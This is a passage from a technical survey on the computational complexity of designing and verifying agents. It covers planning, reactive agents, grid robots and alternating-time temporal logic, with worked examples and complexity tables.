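For a maintenance task, the method marks the bad states and then finds the states from which the environment can force the agent into one. Both versions of the method need at most as many rounds as there are states, and each round takes polynomial time, so the design problem is in P.

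The problem is also P-hard, because evaluating a logic circuit made of AND and OR gates can be reduced to it. Each gate becomes a state, and the agent starts at the output and moves backwards through the circuit. The agent chooses which input to follow at an OR gate, and the environment chooses at an AND gate. If the goal is to reach an input with the value 1, the agent has a winning strategy exactly when the circuit outputs 1. Without the environment's choices, the only question is whether a path leads to the goal, which is the NL-complete problem of one-way streets.

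### Three states and two actions

An engineer might hope to make design easier by keeping the model small. Stewart investigated this by limiting the number of states and actions while still letting τ be a program that reads the whole run. The results are the same for achievement and maintenance:

| States | Actions | Runs of up to *b* actions | Runs of up to 2ᵇ actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 2 or more | PSPACE-complete | NEXPSPACE-complete |
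| 2 | 2 or more | NP-complete | NEXPTIME-complete |
| 3 or more | 1 | coNP-complete | coNEXPTIME-complete |
| 2 | 1 | P-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| 1 | any number | trivial | trivial |

The problem is therefore already as hard with three states and two actions as it is in the general case. The environment for quantified formulas can be reduced to the states *t*, *f* and *good*. Its program can determine from the length of the run which variable comes next, so it can start in *t* instead of a special initial state. It can also return *f* instead of *bad* at the end.

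If the environment has only two states, say "not yet" and "done", then every state before the agent succeeds is "not yet". The agent therefore learns nothing from the environment's replies and can fix all its actions in advance. A list of those actions is a short proof of success, which puts the design problem in NP. If there is only one action, there is only one possible agent, so design is the same as verification, and both are coNP-complete.

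The environment can be complex even though these numbers are small. Three states, two actions and a bound of 40 allow more than 10³¹ potential runs, and τ may respond differently to each. Stewart concludes that making design problems tractable requires restricting τ itself. Requiring τ to run in linear time is not enough, because the hardness proofs still work. He leaves open whether stricter limits, such as logarithmic memory, would help.

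The last column of the table gives the results for Stewart's longer runs. NEXPTIME and NEXPSPACE are like NP and PSPACE, but allow exponential time and exponential memory respectively. Every problem complete for one of the classes in that column is at least as hard as the hardest problems in EXPTIME, which is provably larger than P. This proves that no polynomial-time method exists for these longer runs. For runs of up to *b* actions, the same conclusion depends on unproved assumptions such as P ≠ NP.

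### Runs of unlimited length

Without a bound, even two states and one action can make design undecidable. Take any program *P* with an input *x*. Let the states be *running* and *stopped*, with "wait" as the only action. After *k* waits, τ simulates *P* on *x* for *k* steps and returns *stopped* if *P* has stopped by then, and *running* otherwise. The simulation takes polynomial time in the length of the run, so this is a legitimate environment.

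The only agent reaches *stopped* exactly when *P* stops on *x*. An algorithm for achievement design would therefore solve the halting problem. Since there is only one agent, verification is undecidable too. The environment is deterministic and has only two states, but τ can run a longer simulation as the history grows. A history-independent environment with a finite list of states cannot run such a simulation, and the marking method works there even without a bound.

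Achievement design is still semi-decidable. An algorithm can solve the game with a bound of 1, then 2, then 3, until it finds an agent that guarantees success. If such an agent exists, the search will end, because all the agent's runs reach the goal within some fixed number of actions. Without such a limit, the agent would have runs of every length that had not reached the goal. Because each action has only finitely many possible results, some infinite run would then never reach the goal, and the agent would not guarantee success.

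For maintenance, let *stopped* be the bad state. The agent now succeeds exactly when *P* never stops, and no algorithm can confirm this in every case where it is true. But the same search can confirm failure. If no agent can avoid the bad states forever, the environment can force every agent into one within some fixed number of actions, the same for all agents. An engineer who keeps raising the search bound may learn that an achievement task is possible or that a maintenance task is impossible. In general, no such search can establish that an achievement task is impossible or that a maintenance task is possible.

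### Tasks with several goals and dangers

Laurence and colleagues report that agent design in bounded, history-dependent environments is exactly as hard for any fixed Boolean task formula as for a single achievement task, unless the formula is always true or always false.

In unbounded environments, design is decidable only for those two trivial kinds of formula, and semi-decidable only for monotone ones. A formula is monotone if visiting more states can never turn success into failure. The inspector in the delivery van has a monotone task, which is to see a northern site and a southern site. The search with longer and longer bounds works for this task because a run that has succeeded cannot later fail.

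The task *x* ∧ ¬*y*, to reach a goal and avoid a danger, is not monotone. An environment can take the agent to the goal at once, then simulate *P*, and enter the dangerous state only if *P* stops. The agent succeeds exactly when *P* never stops. The same construction works for every formula that is not monotone, because visiting one more kind of state can always turn some success into failure.

A task formula that is part of the input can also make design hard in a history-independent environment. For example, a road could have one stage for each variable, with a "true" village and a "false" village at each stage. The van chooses one village at every stage, and its task is a formula about which "true" villages it has visited. Some route succeeds exactly when some setting of the variables makes the formula true. Design is therefore NP-complete, even though the map is deterministic and has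 only two villages per variable. With a single achievement task on the same map, design would be in NL.

If a dispatcher chooses the village at every other stage, the map encodes a quantified formula, and the design problem is PSPACE-complete. The road map is still history-independent, and the history matters only because the task formula depends on it.

### Planning and reactive synthesis

Planning researchers study a similar question but encode the environment differently. STRIPS, a planning language from 1971, describes a state by a list of true-or-false conditions, such as "block A is on the table". Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can perform it, and postconditions, which hold afterwards. The environment is deterministic, and the planner knows everything about it. Even so, Bylander proved that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete.

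In the agent model, design in a deterministic environment is no harder than NP-complete because runs are short. A STRIPS plan may be exponentially long, like the failing runs in the model with 40 switches. Bylander's method finds out whether a plan exists without writing it down. To decide whether one state can lead to another within *N* steps, it tries every possible state as a halfway point and applies the same test to each half. It stores only one halfway point for each level of halving, so for 40 conditions it stores about 40 states of 40 bits each.

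As with verification, the difficulty depends on the encoding. Helmert notes in *Computational complexity of classical planning* (2009) that planning takes polynomial time in the number of states and transitions.

Unlike Stewart's limits on numbers, restrictions in STRIPS can apply to the actions themselves. Planning stays PSPACE-complete even if each action has at most two positive preconditions and two postconditions. If actions can only make conditions true, planning is NP-complete, because a plan never needs more actions than there are conditions. If each action has only positive preconditions and a single postcondition, planning takes polynomial time. Bylander's example is a slightly modified version of the blocks world, a standard puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks. One can always put every block on the table and then build the required stacks from the bottom up.

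The boundary between easy and hard planning is still partly unknown. In *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1*, Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026) study planning in which each action has one precondition and one effect. This problem is NP-hard, but nobody has shown whether it is in NP. It would be if the shortest plan always had polynomial length. With six variables there are 64 states, so a shortest plan could in principle need 63 actions. A SAT solver ran for about two weeks and showed that the maximum is 39. This fits the conjecture that exponentially long plans are never necessary, but a result for six variables is weak evidence about the general case.

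When outcomes are uncertain, planning comes closer to the agent model. *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (2025) defines a planning domain in which the agent chooses an action *a* in state *s*, the environment chooses a reaction *ρ* from a permitted set β(*s*, *a*), and a function δ gives the next state. In the notation of the agent model,

$$\tau(s,a)=\{\,\delta(s,a,\rho)\ :\ \rho\in\beta(s,a)\,\}$$

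The marking method still works, but it may take exponential time because each state is again a setting of true-or-false variables. According to *The Trembling-Hand Problem for LTLf Planning* (2024), finding a strategy for an LTLf task in such a domain is EXPTIME-complete in the size of the domain and 2EXPTIME-complete in the size of the formula, so the time may grow as an exponential of an exponential of the formula's size.

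Reactive synthesis starts from a temporal formula and asks for a program that satisfies it whatever inputs arrive. Designers usually write what they know about the environment into the formula as an assumption, in the form "if the clients behave like this, the server must behave like that". The agent model defines the environment and the task separately, so a designer can change one without rewriting the other. The games underlying the two approaches are closely related, and *Non-Deterministic Planning for Hyperproperty Verification* (2024) describes non-deterministic planning as general enough to include reactive synthesis.

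Synthesis tools for full LTL have not become as efficient as model checkers. *Emerson-Lei and Manna-Pnueli Games for LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Synthesis* (2025) attributes this mainly to the need to make Büchi automata deterministic. Suppose the task is to ensure that a door eventually closes and stays closed. A non-deterministic automaton can guess the moment after which the door never opens again. In verification the guess is harmless, because it only has to be right for one run. In a game, the environment can wait for the guess and then open the door, so the automaton has to work from the past alone. Removing the guesses can make the automaton exponentially larger.

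The same paper names two restricted languages, LTLf and GR(1), as the main successes. A typical GR(1) task requires the agent to make certain things happen infinitely often if certain other things happen infinitely often in the environment.

The agent model allows more freedom in describing the environment than these approaches do. Its program for τ can apply any quickly computable rule to the whole history, such as "no action may occur twice". STRIPS can also express this rule, but it needs an extra condition for each action to record whether the agent has already taken that action.

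Because τ can be an arbitrary program, a design algorithm may have no way to learn about it except by running it on one history after another. A STRIPS planner, by contrast, can read which conditions each action changes. It can, for instance, ignore everything that actions make false, solve the easier problem that remains, and use the answer to estimate how far away the goal is. Non-deterministic planners can also handle large sets of states at once if the states share the relevant conditions. We can therefore infer little from the hardness results for arbitrary programs about a particular warehouse or flat whose rules a planner can read and use.

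## What changes if the agent has little memory, or need only succeed sometimes?

The answer to a design problem can be "yes" even if nobody could build the agent, because the agent's rule may be too long to store or too slow to compute. Laurence and colleagues raised this objection to the earlier design results, including several of their own, and studied agents with short programs instead. A designer can also accept an agent that doesn't succeed on every run.

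### Agent functions and agent programs

*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) distinguishes an agent function from an agent program. The function gives an action for every sequence of percepts. The program runs on a particular machine, which can execute only a limited number of instructions between percepts. If the program has not chosen an action in time, the machine does nothing or repeats its last action.

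Every program *l* on a machine *M* therefore produces some agent function, written *Agent*(*l*, *M*), but many agent functions have no program on *M* that produces them. If 𝓛 is the set of programs that *M* can run, the feasible functions are

$$Feasible(M)=\{\,f\ :\ f=Agent(l,M)\text{ for some }l\in\mathcal{L}\,\}$$

A computable function may still be infeasible, because the right action may come too late. For example, a chess program could in principle find the best move by searching every continuation to the end of the game, but under tournament rules it would run out of time and lose.

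Russell and Subramanian call a program bounded-optimal if no other program on the same machine has a higher expected utility in the given environments. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2^(2²⁶) different programs, and at least one of them must be the best at tournament chess, although nobody knows which. A bounded-optimal program may still fail its task, because the definition compares it only with other programs.

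For a simple mail sorter, Russell and Subramanian can work out the best program. Suppose the sorter has three rules for reading an address. They take 2, 5 and 7 seconds, and the decisions they produce are worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The next letter arrives at a random moment within ten seconds, and the sorter then has to use the best rule it has finished. If it runs the three rules in order, only the first has finished for half of the possible arrival times, and the second has also finished for another three-tenths. The expected value is

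$$0.5\times0.2+0.3\times0.5=0.25$$

No order does better. The 7-second rule on its own is worth only 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, although it would be the best choice if the next letter always took exactly ten seconds.

Complexity classes can also limit an agent's computing time, but only across more than one environment. In a single bounded environment, a program could store all the right actions in a table, so requiring it to run in polynomial time would exclude nothing. *Computationally Feasible Strategies* (2023) therefore considers an infinite series of models, generated by one program, and requires the strategy to stay within a complexity class across the whole series. It predicts "mostly bad news" about whether an algorithm can check that such a strategy exists.

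### Agents with short programs

Laurence and colleagues limit what the agent can use to choose its next action. A reactive agent uses only the current state:

$$last(r)=last(r')\ \Rightarrow\ Ag(r)=Ag(r')$$

Here *last*(*r*) is the final state of run *r*. A *k*-reactive agent uses the last *k* states and the actions between them. An oblivious agent uses only the number of actions it has taken.

Of the robot vacuum cleaner's earlier rules, "clean, cross, repeat" is oblivious because it works without sensors, and "if the room is dirty, clean it; otherwise cross" is reactive.

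The delivery van needs memory to deliver both crates correctly. The two reactive agents, *Ag*₁ and *Ag*₄, each do the same thing at the fork whatever the load, so each takes one of the two crates to the wrong warehouse. An oblivious agent has the same problem, since its third action is fixed in advance. *Ag*₂ delivers both crates correctly. It is 2-reactive, because the state before the fork is the bay where the van loaded.

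Looking back a fixed number of steps can be a wasteful way to remember something. If the road from the bays to the fork took ten actions instead of one, the van would have to be 11-reactive to look back as far as the bay. With the nine extra states along the road, its complete table would have almost nine million billion rows, although hardly any of them could ever be needed. A single bit of memory to record the load would be enough.

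Oblivious agents can do some things that reactive agents cannot. Suppose a padlock opens after the turns left, left, right, and looks the same until then. A reactive agent turns the same way forever. A 2-reactive agent also fails, because it cannot distinguish one left turn from two. An oblivious agent can open the padlock by following a list of the three turns. Laurence and colleagues suggest regarding oblivious agents as "0-reactive", but this understates what they can do, because for any fixed *k* there is a padlock that an oblivious agent can open and a *k*-reactive agent cannot.

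The next table gives the size of each kind of program and how hard it is to find out whether a successful agent of that kind exists. The environment is history-dependent and bounded, the task is an achievement task, and *m* is the largest number of actions that an oblivious agent may take.

| What the agent uses | Size of its program in bits | Deterministic environment | Non-deterministic environment |
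|---|---|---|---|
| The whole run | may be exponential | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| The last *k* states, for a fixed *k* | about (\|*E*\|×\|*Ac*\|)ᵏ log \|*Ac*\| | NP-complete | Σ₂-complete |
| The current state | \|*E*\| log \|*Ac*\| | NP-complete | Σ₂-complete |
| The number of actions taken | *m* log \|*Ac*\| | NP-complete | Σ₂-complete |

A reactive agent's program is short only compared with a list of the states. For the environment with 40 on-off switches and two actions, the program could need 2⁴⁰ bits, or about 137 gigabytes. Laurence and colleagues mention a similar objection Ginsberg made in 1989, that plans covering every state would not scale.

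### Why forgetting makes design easier

The design problem for reactive agents is in Σ₂ because a reactive agent's table of actions is always short, while the rule of an agent with full memory may not be.

The earlier formula that begins ∃*x* ∀*y* ∃*z* and requires exactly one of *y* and *z* to be true helps show why the problem is also Σ₂-hard. In the environment built from that formula, the agent can still see *y* in the state when it chooses *z*, so a reactive agent can succeed. We can modify this environment by adding a state called *ask*. After the environment sets *y*, the agent must perform the action "continue", which leads to *ask*, and it can choose *z* only there.

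An agent with full memory can still succeed by setting *z* to the opposite of *y*. A reactive agent has only one action for *ask*, so it gives *z* the same value on every run. The environment can always set *y* to that value, which makes the agent fail. For reactive agents, the question becomes ∃*x* ∃*z* ∀*y*.

Laurence and colleagues use this idea with any number of variables. The agent makes each choice in a separate state, which does not show the environment's earlier replies. A reactive agent must therefore fix all its variables in advance, so it succeeds on every run only if its values make the formula true for all possible replies. Deciding whether such values exist is Σ₂-complete. An agent with full memory could base each choice on the replies so far, and the same environment would then encode the alternating formulas that make design PSPACE-complete.

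Letting the agent remember a few more steps does not change the difficulty of the problem. For any fixed *k*, a modeller can replace each state by a chain of *k* copies, so that the agent learns no more from the last *k* states than it did from one state before. If *k* can be as large as the length of the run, the agent has full memory and the problem is PSPACE-complete again.

In a deterministic environment, a reactive agent's table determines a single run, which is quick to check. Deciding whether a successful reactive agent exists is therefore in NP, and it is NP-complete, as it is for agents with full memory. The two problems can still have different answers for the same environment and task, as they do for the padlock.

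Limiting memory does not make verification easier in the same way. The agent in the earlier hardness proof could only wait, so it was both reactive and oblivious, yet verifying it was still coNP-hard.

An oblivious agent can also be hard to design in a history-independent environment if its number of actions has no stated limit. Laurence and colleagues report that the problem is decidable for every Boolean task formula, but PSPACE-hard when the task is to reach a goal and avoid a danger. The agent cannot see the result of its actions, so each action has to suit every state it might be in. A search has to track the set of those states, and 40 states have about 1.1 trillion subsets. If the agent could see the current state, the same design problem could be solved in polynomial time.

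### When memory is unnecessary

In a history-independent environment whose runs have no length limit, memory does not help an agent that has to reach one set of goal states and avoid one set of bad states. If any agent can guarantee this, a reactive agent can too. We can construct it as follows:

1. Find the safe states, from which some agent can avoid the bad states for the rest of the run. In each safe state, keep only the actions whose possible results are all safe.
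2. Mark the safe goal states and work backwards from them, as in the method for achievement tasks, using only the actions that remain.
3. In each marked state that is not a goal, choose an action whose results were all marked in earlier rounds. In every other safe state, choose any remaining action.

If *e*₀ is marked, each action in the table takes the agent to a state marked in an earlier round until it reaches a goal. After that, the same table keeps it among the safe states. What can happen next doesn't depend on how the agent reached its current state, so it never has to act differently when it returns to a state.

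A time limit can make memory necessary. Suppose a van may reach a junction with either one action left or nine. A shortcut leads to the goal in one action and then to a bad state in the next, while a safe road reaches the goal in four. The van must take the shortcut if it has one action left and the safe road if it has nine, so it needs a clock.

A second goal can also make memory necessary. If a kitchen and a bedroom can be entered only from the hall, a reactive robot that has to visit both will go from the hall to the same room every time and never reach the other. The van's delivery task likewise combines several goals, since the right warehouse depends on which bay the van has visited.

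### Success on only some runs

The design problems so far require success on every run. Wooldridge and Dunne also considered the optimistic version, which asks only for an agent with at least some chance of success:

$$\exists Ag\ \exists r\in C(Ag,Env)\quad \Psi(r)=1$$

For any possible run, some agent performs exactly the actions in it, so an agent that sometimes succeeds exists if and only if the environment has a successful run. If judging a run takes polynomial time, the problem is in NP, since a successful run is a short proof that such an agent exists. The problem is also NP-hard, because in the earlier environment where the agent only waits, some run succeeds exactly when some setting of the variables makes the formula true.

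The optimistic problem is easier than ordinary design because the agent only has to succeed for some possible behaviour of the environment, not all of it. In the flat with the cat, the robot can get both rooms clean at once if the cat sleeps. A fixed list of actions is enough to produce one successful run, so if every action is always possible, an oblivious agent can have a chance of success whenever any agent can.

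Suppose instead that the agent has to succeed with probability above *p*, and that each possible next state has a stated probability. The best achievable probability of success after a run *r* is

$$V(r)=\begin{cases}\Psi(r) & \text{if } r \text{ is complete}\\[4pt] \displaystyle\max_{a}\ \sum_{s\in\tau(r,a)}P(s\mid r,a)\,V(r\,a\,s) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where the maximum covers the actions that are possible after *r*. A suitable agent exists exactly when *V*(*e*₀) > *p*.

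The flat gives a short example. Suppose the cat muddies the room behind the robot on half of its crossings, and both rooms are dirty at the start. The robot cleans one room and crosses. If the cat stays away, one more action finishes the job. Otherwise, both rooms are dirty again and the robot has used two actions. With *m* actions left and both rooms dirty, the best probability is therefore

$$v_m=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,v_{m-2}\quad(m\ge3),\qquad v_1=v_2=0$$

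This gives a success probability of 1/2 for three actions, 3/4 for five, 15/16 for nine and 31/32 for eleven. With *p* = 0.95, eleven actions are enough and nine are not. No number of actions guarantees success, but the reactive rule of cleaning dirty rooms and otherwise crossing achieves the best probability for any number of actions.

In general, the calculation may have to visit exponentially many runs, but it can reuse the same memory for each, so the problem is in PSPACE. It is also PSPACE-hard. If all possible next states are equally likely, every run of *b* actions has a probability of at least 1/|*E*|ᵇ. An agent that fails on even one run therefore cannot exceed

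$$p=1-\frac{1}{|E|^{b}}$$

so asking for a probability above this threshold is the same as asking for guaranteed success. In a history-independent environment given as a list, a table with one entry for each state and number of remaining actions is enough for a single achievement or maintenance task, and filling it in takes polynomial time.

One can also ask whether most agents succeed. In a deterministic environment where every action is always possible and all runs have *b* actions, each agent has one run, and every list of *b* actions belongs to equally many agents. Most agents therefore succeed exactly when more than half of these lists lead to success. Deciding whether this holds is complete for PP, the class of problems for which a polynomial-time program with random choices outputs "yes" more than half the time exactly when "yes" is correct. The proof of hardness uses an environment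 where the agent's actions set the variables of a formula. Most agents then succeed exactly when most settings make the formula true, and deciding whether most settings do so is a standard PP-complete problem.

Deciding whether more than half of the agents succeed appears to be very hard, since PP contains both NP and coNP, but a designer seldom needs to know whether the share is just above or just below one half. Testing 1,000 randomly chosen agents gives an estimate within about three percentage points of the true share 95 percent of the time. If most agents succeed, picking agents at random finds a successful one in fewer than two attempts on average.

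### Robots on a grid

In *Exploring Options for Efficiently Evaluating the Playability of Computer Game Agents*, Wareham and Watson criticise the general models behind such results. They argue that allowing arbitrary programs or logical formulas makes intractability "unsurprising" and the results "unenlightening" about which restrictions would help. The first criticism is fair, because the environment's program in the hardness proofs evaluates a logical formula, which no flat or warehouse does. The second goes too far, because determinism, history-independence and limited memory can all make design easier. Still, an engineer cannot use these models to find out whether better sensors or fewer robots would help.

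*Creating Teams of Simple Agents for Specified Tasks* (Wareham, 2022) uses a more concrete model. Robots move on a grid whose squares have types, such as grass or gravel. Each robot has a finite number of internal states and a list of rules, such as "if the square to the north is gravel, go east". Robots sense squares up to a fixed distance and may change nearby squares, but cannot send messages. They move at the same time, and the team fails if two try to enter the same square. The model has no randomness or sensor error.

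Even so, verification is NP-hard for identical robots that have one internal state and never change a square. One could watch the team, but the task may take too long. In Wareham's proof, the positions of several robots represent the values of logical variables, and these positions change like the digits of a counter until the team has tried every combination of values. Another robot reaches its target if some combination makes a given formula true. With 40 variables, this may take more than a trillion steps. *Environmental Sensing Options for Robot Teams* (Wareham and Vardy, 2022) describes a proof that needs only one robot, which changes squares and so uses the grid as a computer's memory.

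To exclude such long runs, Wareham gives the team at most 10(|*E*| + |*Q*|)³ steps, where |*E*| is the number of squares and |*Q*| the number of internal states. For 100 squares and one internal state, the limit is about 10.3 million steps. Simulating a team for that long takes polynomial time, so verification becomes tractable.

Choosing a robot's rules from a library is NP-hard, even for one robot that has one internal state and senses only the square it is on. The proof uses a problem like placing *k* fire stations so that every town has one or borders on a town that has one. The grid has a column for each town, with squares marked for that town and its neighbours. The robot goes north by default, and each of its *k* other rules makes it go east on the mark for one town. It can get past every column exactly when putting stations in the *k* towns in its rules would solve the placement problem.

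If the robot knew its position and could have a separate rule for each square, it could just walk to the far corner. The task is difficult because the robot has poor sensors and a short list of rules. A model with perfect sensing and unlimited programs leaves out both of these limits.

Choosing a team from a library of complete robots is easier if all the team's members must be identical, because the designer can simulate a team of each kind in turn. With two kinds of robot, the problem is NP-hard. A team of 40 robots, each of either kind, allows 2⁴⁰ combinations. Assuming P ≠ NP and that random choices cannot make hard problems easy, Wareham also rules out polynomial-time methods that are right with high probability on every input, so evolutionary algorithms are not a general solution.

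Wareham and Vardy look for restrictions that would help. They call a problem fixed-parameter tractable if its running time is at most *f*(*K*) × *n*ᶜ, where *n* is the size of the input, *c* is a constant and *K* is the set of restricted quantities. The time may then grow exponentially or faster with the quantities in *K*, but only polynomially with everything else. This table gives some of their results for robots that see the types of squares and have to build something within the time limit:

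| What the designer chooses | Enough to make the problem tractable | Not enough |
|---|---|---|
| A robot's rules, from a library | Few internal states and a small library | One robot with one internal state and few rules that senses only its own square |
| A team, from a library of robots | A small team and a small library | A small team whose robots have three internal states and sense only adjacent squares |
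| The environment | Few squares and few types of square | Either of these alone |
| The team and the environment | A small library, few squares and few types of square | One robot in the library and few squares |

All the known algorithms for the tractable cases try every candidate. Nine squares of five possible types give about two million environments, which a computer can check, but 25 squares give about 3 × 10¹⁷. Most of the useful restrictions found so far keep the number of candidates small. One exception is choosing a small team from a large library, which is also tractable if the robots have few internal states and a short sensing distance, and there are few types of square. The library can then contain only a limited number of robots that behave differently. Wareham and Vardy found much the same pattern for robots that follow something like a smell instead of seeing squares.

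Wareham and Watson found a similar case in computer games. They ask whether a player can obtain certain items and facts by dealing with the game's characters, for instance by intimidating a shopkeeper into handing over an amulet. The question is optimistic because one successful way to play is enough. It is NP-hard even with one character, but tractable if the number of characters, the interactions available in each state and the length of the game are all small. With five characters, three interactions each and six moves, there are at most 15⁶ ways to play, or about 11 million. Removing any one of the three limits makes the problem intractable.

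The "not enough" results for fixed parameters depend on the conjecture FPT ≠ W[1], which Wareham and Vardy describe as widely believed. One argument for the conjecture was that it follows from the Exponential Time Hypothesis. OpenAI and Anthropic refuted that hypothesis in October 2026, which removes this argument but does not show that the conjecture is false. The NP-hardness results do not depend on the conjecture.

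Wareham and Vardy point out that their hardness results also apply to all more realistic models that include the simple grid as a special case, such as those with obstacles, a third dimension or unreliable movement. The results do not automatically apply to robots that move continuously, because replacing whole steps with continuous quantities can make a problem easier or harder. For example, integer programming with variables restricted to 0 and 1 is NP-hard, while linear programming, which allows fractions, takes polynomial time.

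## What has to be added when there are several agents?

In the delivery van example, the dispatcher is part of the environment. When the van leaves the depot, the state transformer function gives both bays as possible next states, and a guarantee has to hold for both. This is the right model for finding out what the van can achieve whatever the dispatcher does. But if the van and the dispatcher work for the same company, they may be able to agree on a plan that ensures the van visits the northern bay, which the van cannot ensure alone. To determine what they can guarantee together, we need a model that records who makes which choice.

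Neither the state transformer function nor the set of possible runs shows whether agents choose simultaneously or one sees the other's choice first. In *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman give an example with two programs, one controlling the variable *x* and the other *y*. Both variables start as false. At each step, the first program may set *x* permanently to true, and the second sets *y* to true or false. In one version, the programs choose simultaneously. In another, the second program reads the new value of *x* before it sets *y*.

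The first program's state transformer function is the same in both versions, because *y* may take either value whatever the program does. The possible runs are the same too. But only in the second version can the second program always keep *y* equal to *x*. This difference affects what the second program can do, but not what the first can guarantee alone, since such a guarantee has to cover every value of *y*.

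### What a coalition can ensure

A concurrent game structure gives each agent its own actions:

$$G=\langle N,\ E,\ e_0,\ (Ac_i)_{i\in N},\ \delta\rangle,\qquad \delta:\ E\times Ac_1\times\cdots\times Ac_k\to E$$

*N* is the set of agents, numbered 1 to *k*. *E* is again a finite set of states, *e*₀ is the initial state, and *Ac*ᵢ is the set of actions of agent *i*. All the agents choose their actions at once, and δ gives the next state. Unlike τ, δ returns a single state, because all the uncertainty now comes from the agents' choices. A modeller can add a cat or the weather as another agent.

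A strategy for agent *i* is a function σᵢ from finite sequences of states to actions. It is the same as an agent in the earlier model, except that it depends only on past states. A coalition *C* is any set of agents, and a collective strategy σ_C has one strategy for each member. If the members follow σ_C from state *e*, the other agents' choices determine which run occurs, and *out*(*e*, σ_C) is the set of possible runs.

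Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) adds a symbol for what a coalition can ensure:

$$e\models\langle\!\langle C\rangle\!\rangle\varphi\iff \exists\sigma_C\ \ \forall r\in out(e,\sigma_C)\quad r\models\varphi$$

A coalition *C* can ensure φ if its members have strategies that make φ true whatever everyone else does. In ATL, φ has a single temporal operator, such as ◇ or □, applied to statements about states. These statements may themselves contain coalitions. The larger language ATL\* allows any LTL formula after the coalition.

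Several earlier problems are special cases. The formula ⟨⟨1⟩⟩φ expresses the design problem for agent 1. If the coalition contains every agent, the formula requires only that some run satisfies φ, as in the optimistic design problem. If the coalition contains no agents, the formula requires every run to satisfy φ, which is the verification problem once the agents' rules are part of the structure.

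Alur and colleagues use a protocol for processors that share memory to show why the choice of coalition matters. The protocol's specification required that it always be possible for a given processor *a* to read eventually and to write eventually. A system can meet this requirement even if *a* gets access only when all the other processors cooperate. The ATL formula ⟨⟨*a*⟩⟩◇*read* ∧ ⟨⟨*a*⟩⟩◇*write* requires that *a* be able to get access whatever the others do.

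Bulling, Dix and Jamroga's *Model Checking Logics of Strategic Ability* gives an example in which two robots stand on opposite sides of a carriage on a circular track with positions 0, 1 and 2. At each step, each robot either pushes or waits. If only robot 1 pushes, the carriage moves from 0 to 1, from 1 to 2, or from 2 to 0. If only robot 2 pushes, the carriage moves the other way. If both push or both wait, the carriage stays where it is. The propositions *p*₀, *p*₁ and *p*₂ mean that the carriage is at position 0, 1 and 2 respectively.

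| Formula | True at position 0? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| ⟨⟨1⟩⟩◇*p*₁ | no | If robot 2 always does the same as robot 1, the carriage never moves |
| ⟨⟨1⟩⟩□¬*p*₁ | yes | Robot 1 waits at 0 and pushes at 2 |
| ⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩◇*p*₁ | yes | Robot 1 pushes once while robot 2 waits |
| ⟨⟨1⟩⟩○*p*₀ | no | Robot 2 may do the opposite of robot 1 |
| ⟨⟨2⟩⟩○¬*p*₀ | no | Robot 1 may do the same as robot 2 |

The last two rows have no counterpart in the single-agent model. In a bounded game where the environment replies to each action, one side always has a winning strategy. When the agents choose simultaneously, it is possible that neither side has one. For example, robot 1 cannot ensure that the carriage is still at 0 after the next step, and robot 2 cannot ensure that it has moved.

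A guarantee for one agent also still holds when others are added. Alur and colleagues point out that if ⟨⟨*a*⟩⟩◇φ is true of a component *a* on its own, with everything outside it free to behave in any way, it stays true when *a* becomes part of a larger system. The weaker statement that φ is possible may become false, because the new components may prevent φ.

### Three ways to write down the model

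An algorithm can check an ATL formula with the marking method from the single-agent design problem, using the coalition's joint actions in place of the agent's actions. For ⟨⟨1⟩⟩□¬*p*₁, it starts with the positions where *p*₁ is false, 0 and 2. It then removes any position from which robot 1 cannot keep the carriage in the set for another step. If robot 1 waits at 0, the carriage stays there or robot 2 moves it to 2. If robot 1 pushes at 2, the carriage stays there or moves to 0. The algorithm therefore removes neither position, and the formula is true at both.

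Alur and colleagues show that this takes time proportional to the number of transitions in the model times the length of the formula. The carriage model has twelve transitions, one for each of four pairs of actions at each of three positions. The problem is P-complete, like the corresponding single-agent design problem.

#### Counting the agents

A model with *n* states and *k* agents, each with *d* actions, has *n* × *dᵏ* transitions, so the number of transitions grows exponentially with the number of agents. If 30 robots push the carriage, it still has three positions, but the model has 3 × 2³⁰ transitions, or more than three billion. A one-line rule may describe them all, such as "the carriage moves in the direction in which more robots push". "Linear time" is therefore a fair description only if the number of agents is fixed or someone has already listed all the transitions.

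Suppose the input instead lists the states and agents and gives the transitions as a short rule. Even a question about a single step then has the form of a Σ₂ problem, "is there a joint action for the coalition such that, for all actions of the others, …?" *On the Complexity of Practical ATL Model Checking* (van der Hoek, Lomuscio and Wooldridge, 2006) cites a result that ATL model checking with such an input is Σ₂-complete. According to Bulling and colleagues, this holds only for formulas that apply "not" only to basic statements such as *p*₁. For all of ATL, the problem is complete for Δ₃, the class of problems that a polynomial-time program can solve if it is given the answers to Σ₂ problems it generates along the way. It needs several answers because a formula may nest one claim about a coalition inside another.

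#### Models written as programs

Listing the states is often impossible as well, since 30 Boolean variables give up to 2³⁰ = 1,073,741,824 states. Practical tools therefore describe a system by its variables. Van der Hoek and colleagues study a simplified version of the Reactive Modules Language, which the ATL model checker MOCHA uses. Each agent is a module that controls some of the variables. Its program is a set of commands, each with a condition and an effect, such as "if *x* and *y* are true, *x* may become false". If the conditions of several commands are true, the module chooses which command to carry out.

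Suppose three modules control ten Boolean variables each, and each module can change one of its variables or do nothing. Each state then has 11³ = 1,331 transitions, and the whole model has about 1.4 trillion. At a billion transitions a second, one pass through the model takes 24 minutes. Doubling the number of variables only doubles the length of the program, but one pass then takes about 340,000 years.

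Van der Hoek and colleagues prove that ATL model checking for such programs is EXPTIME-complete, even with only three modules. It therefore has no polynomial-time algorithm, whether or not P equals NP. Their proof uses a game in which two players take turns setting one of their own variables, and a player wins by making a given formula true. Deciding whether a player can force a win is EXPTIME-complete. Two modules represent the players, and the third keeps track of whose turn it is. For a single reactive agent with an achievement or maintenance task, the same change of encoding raised the complexity of verification only from NL-complete to PSPACE-complete.

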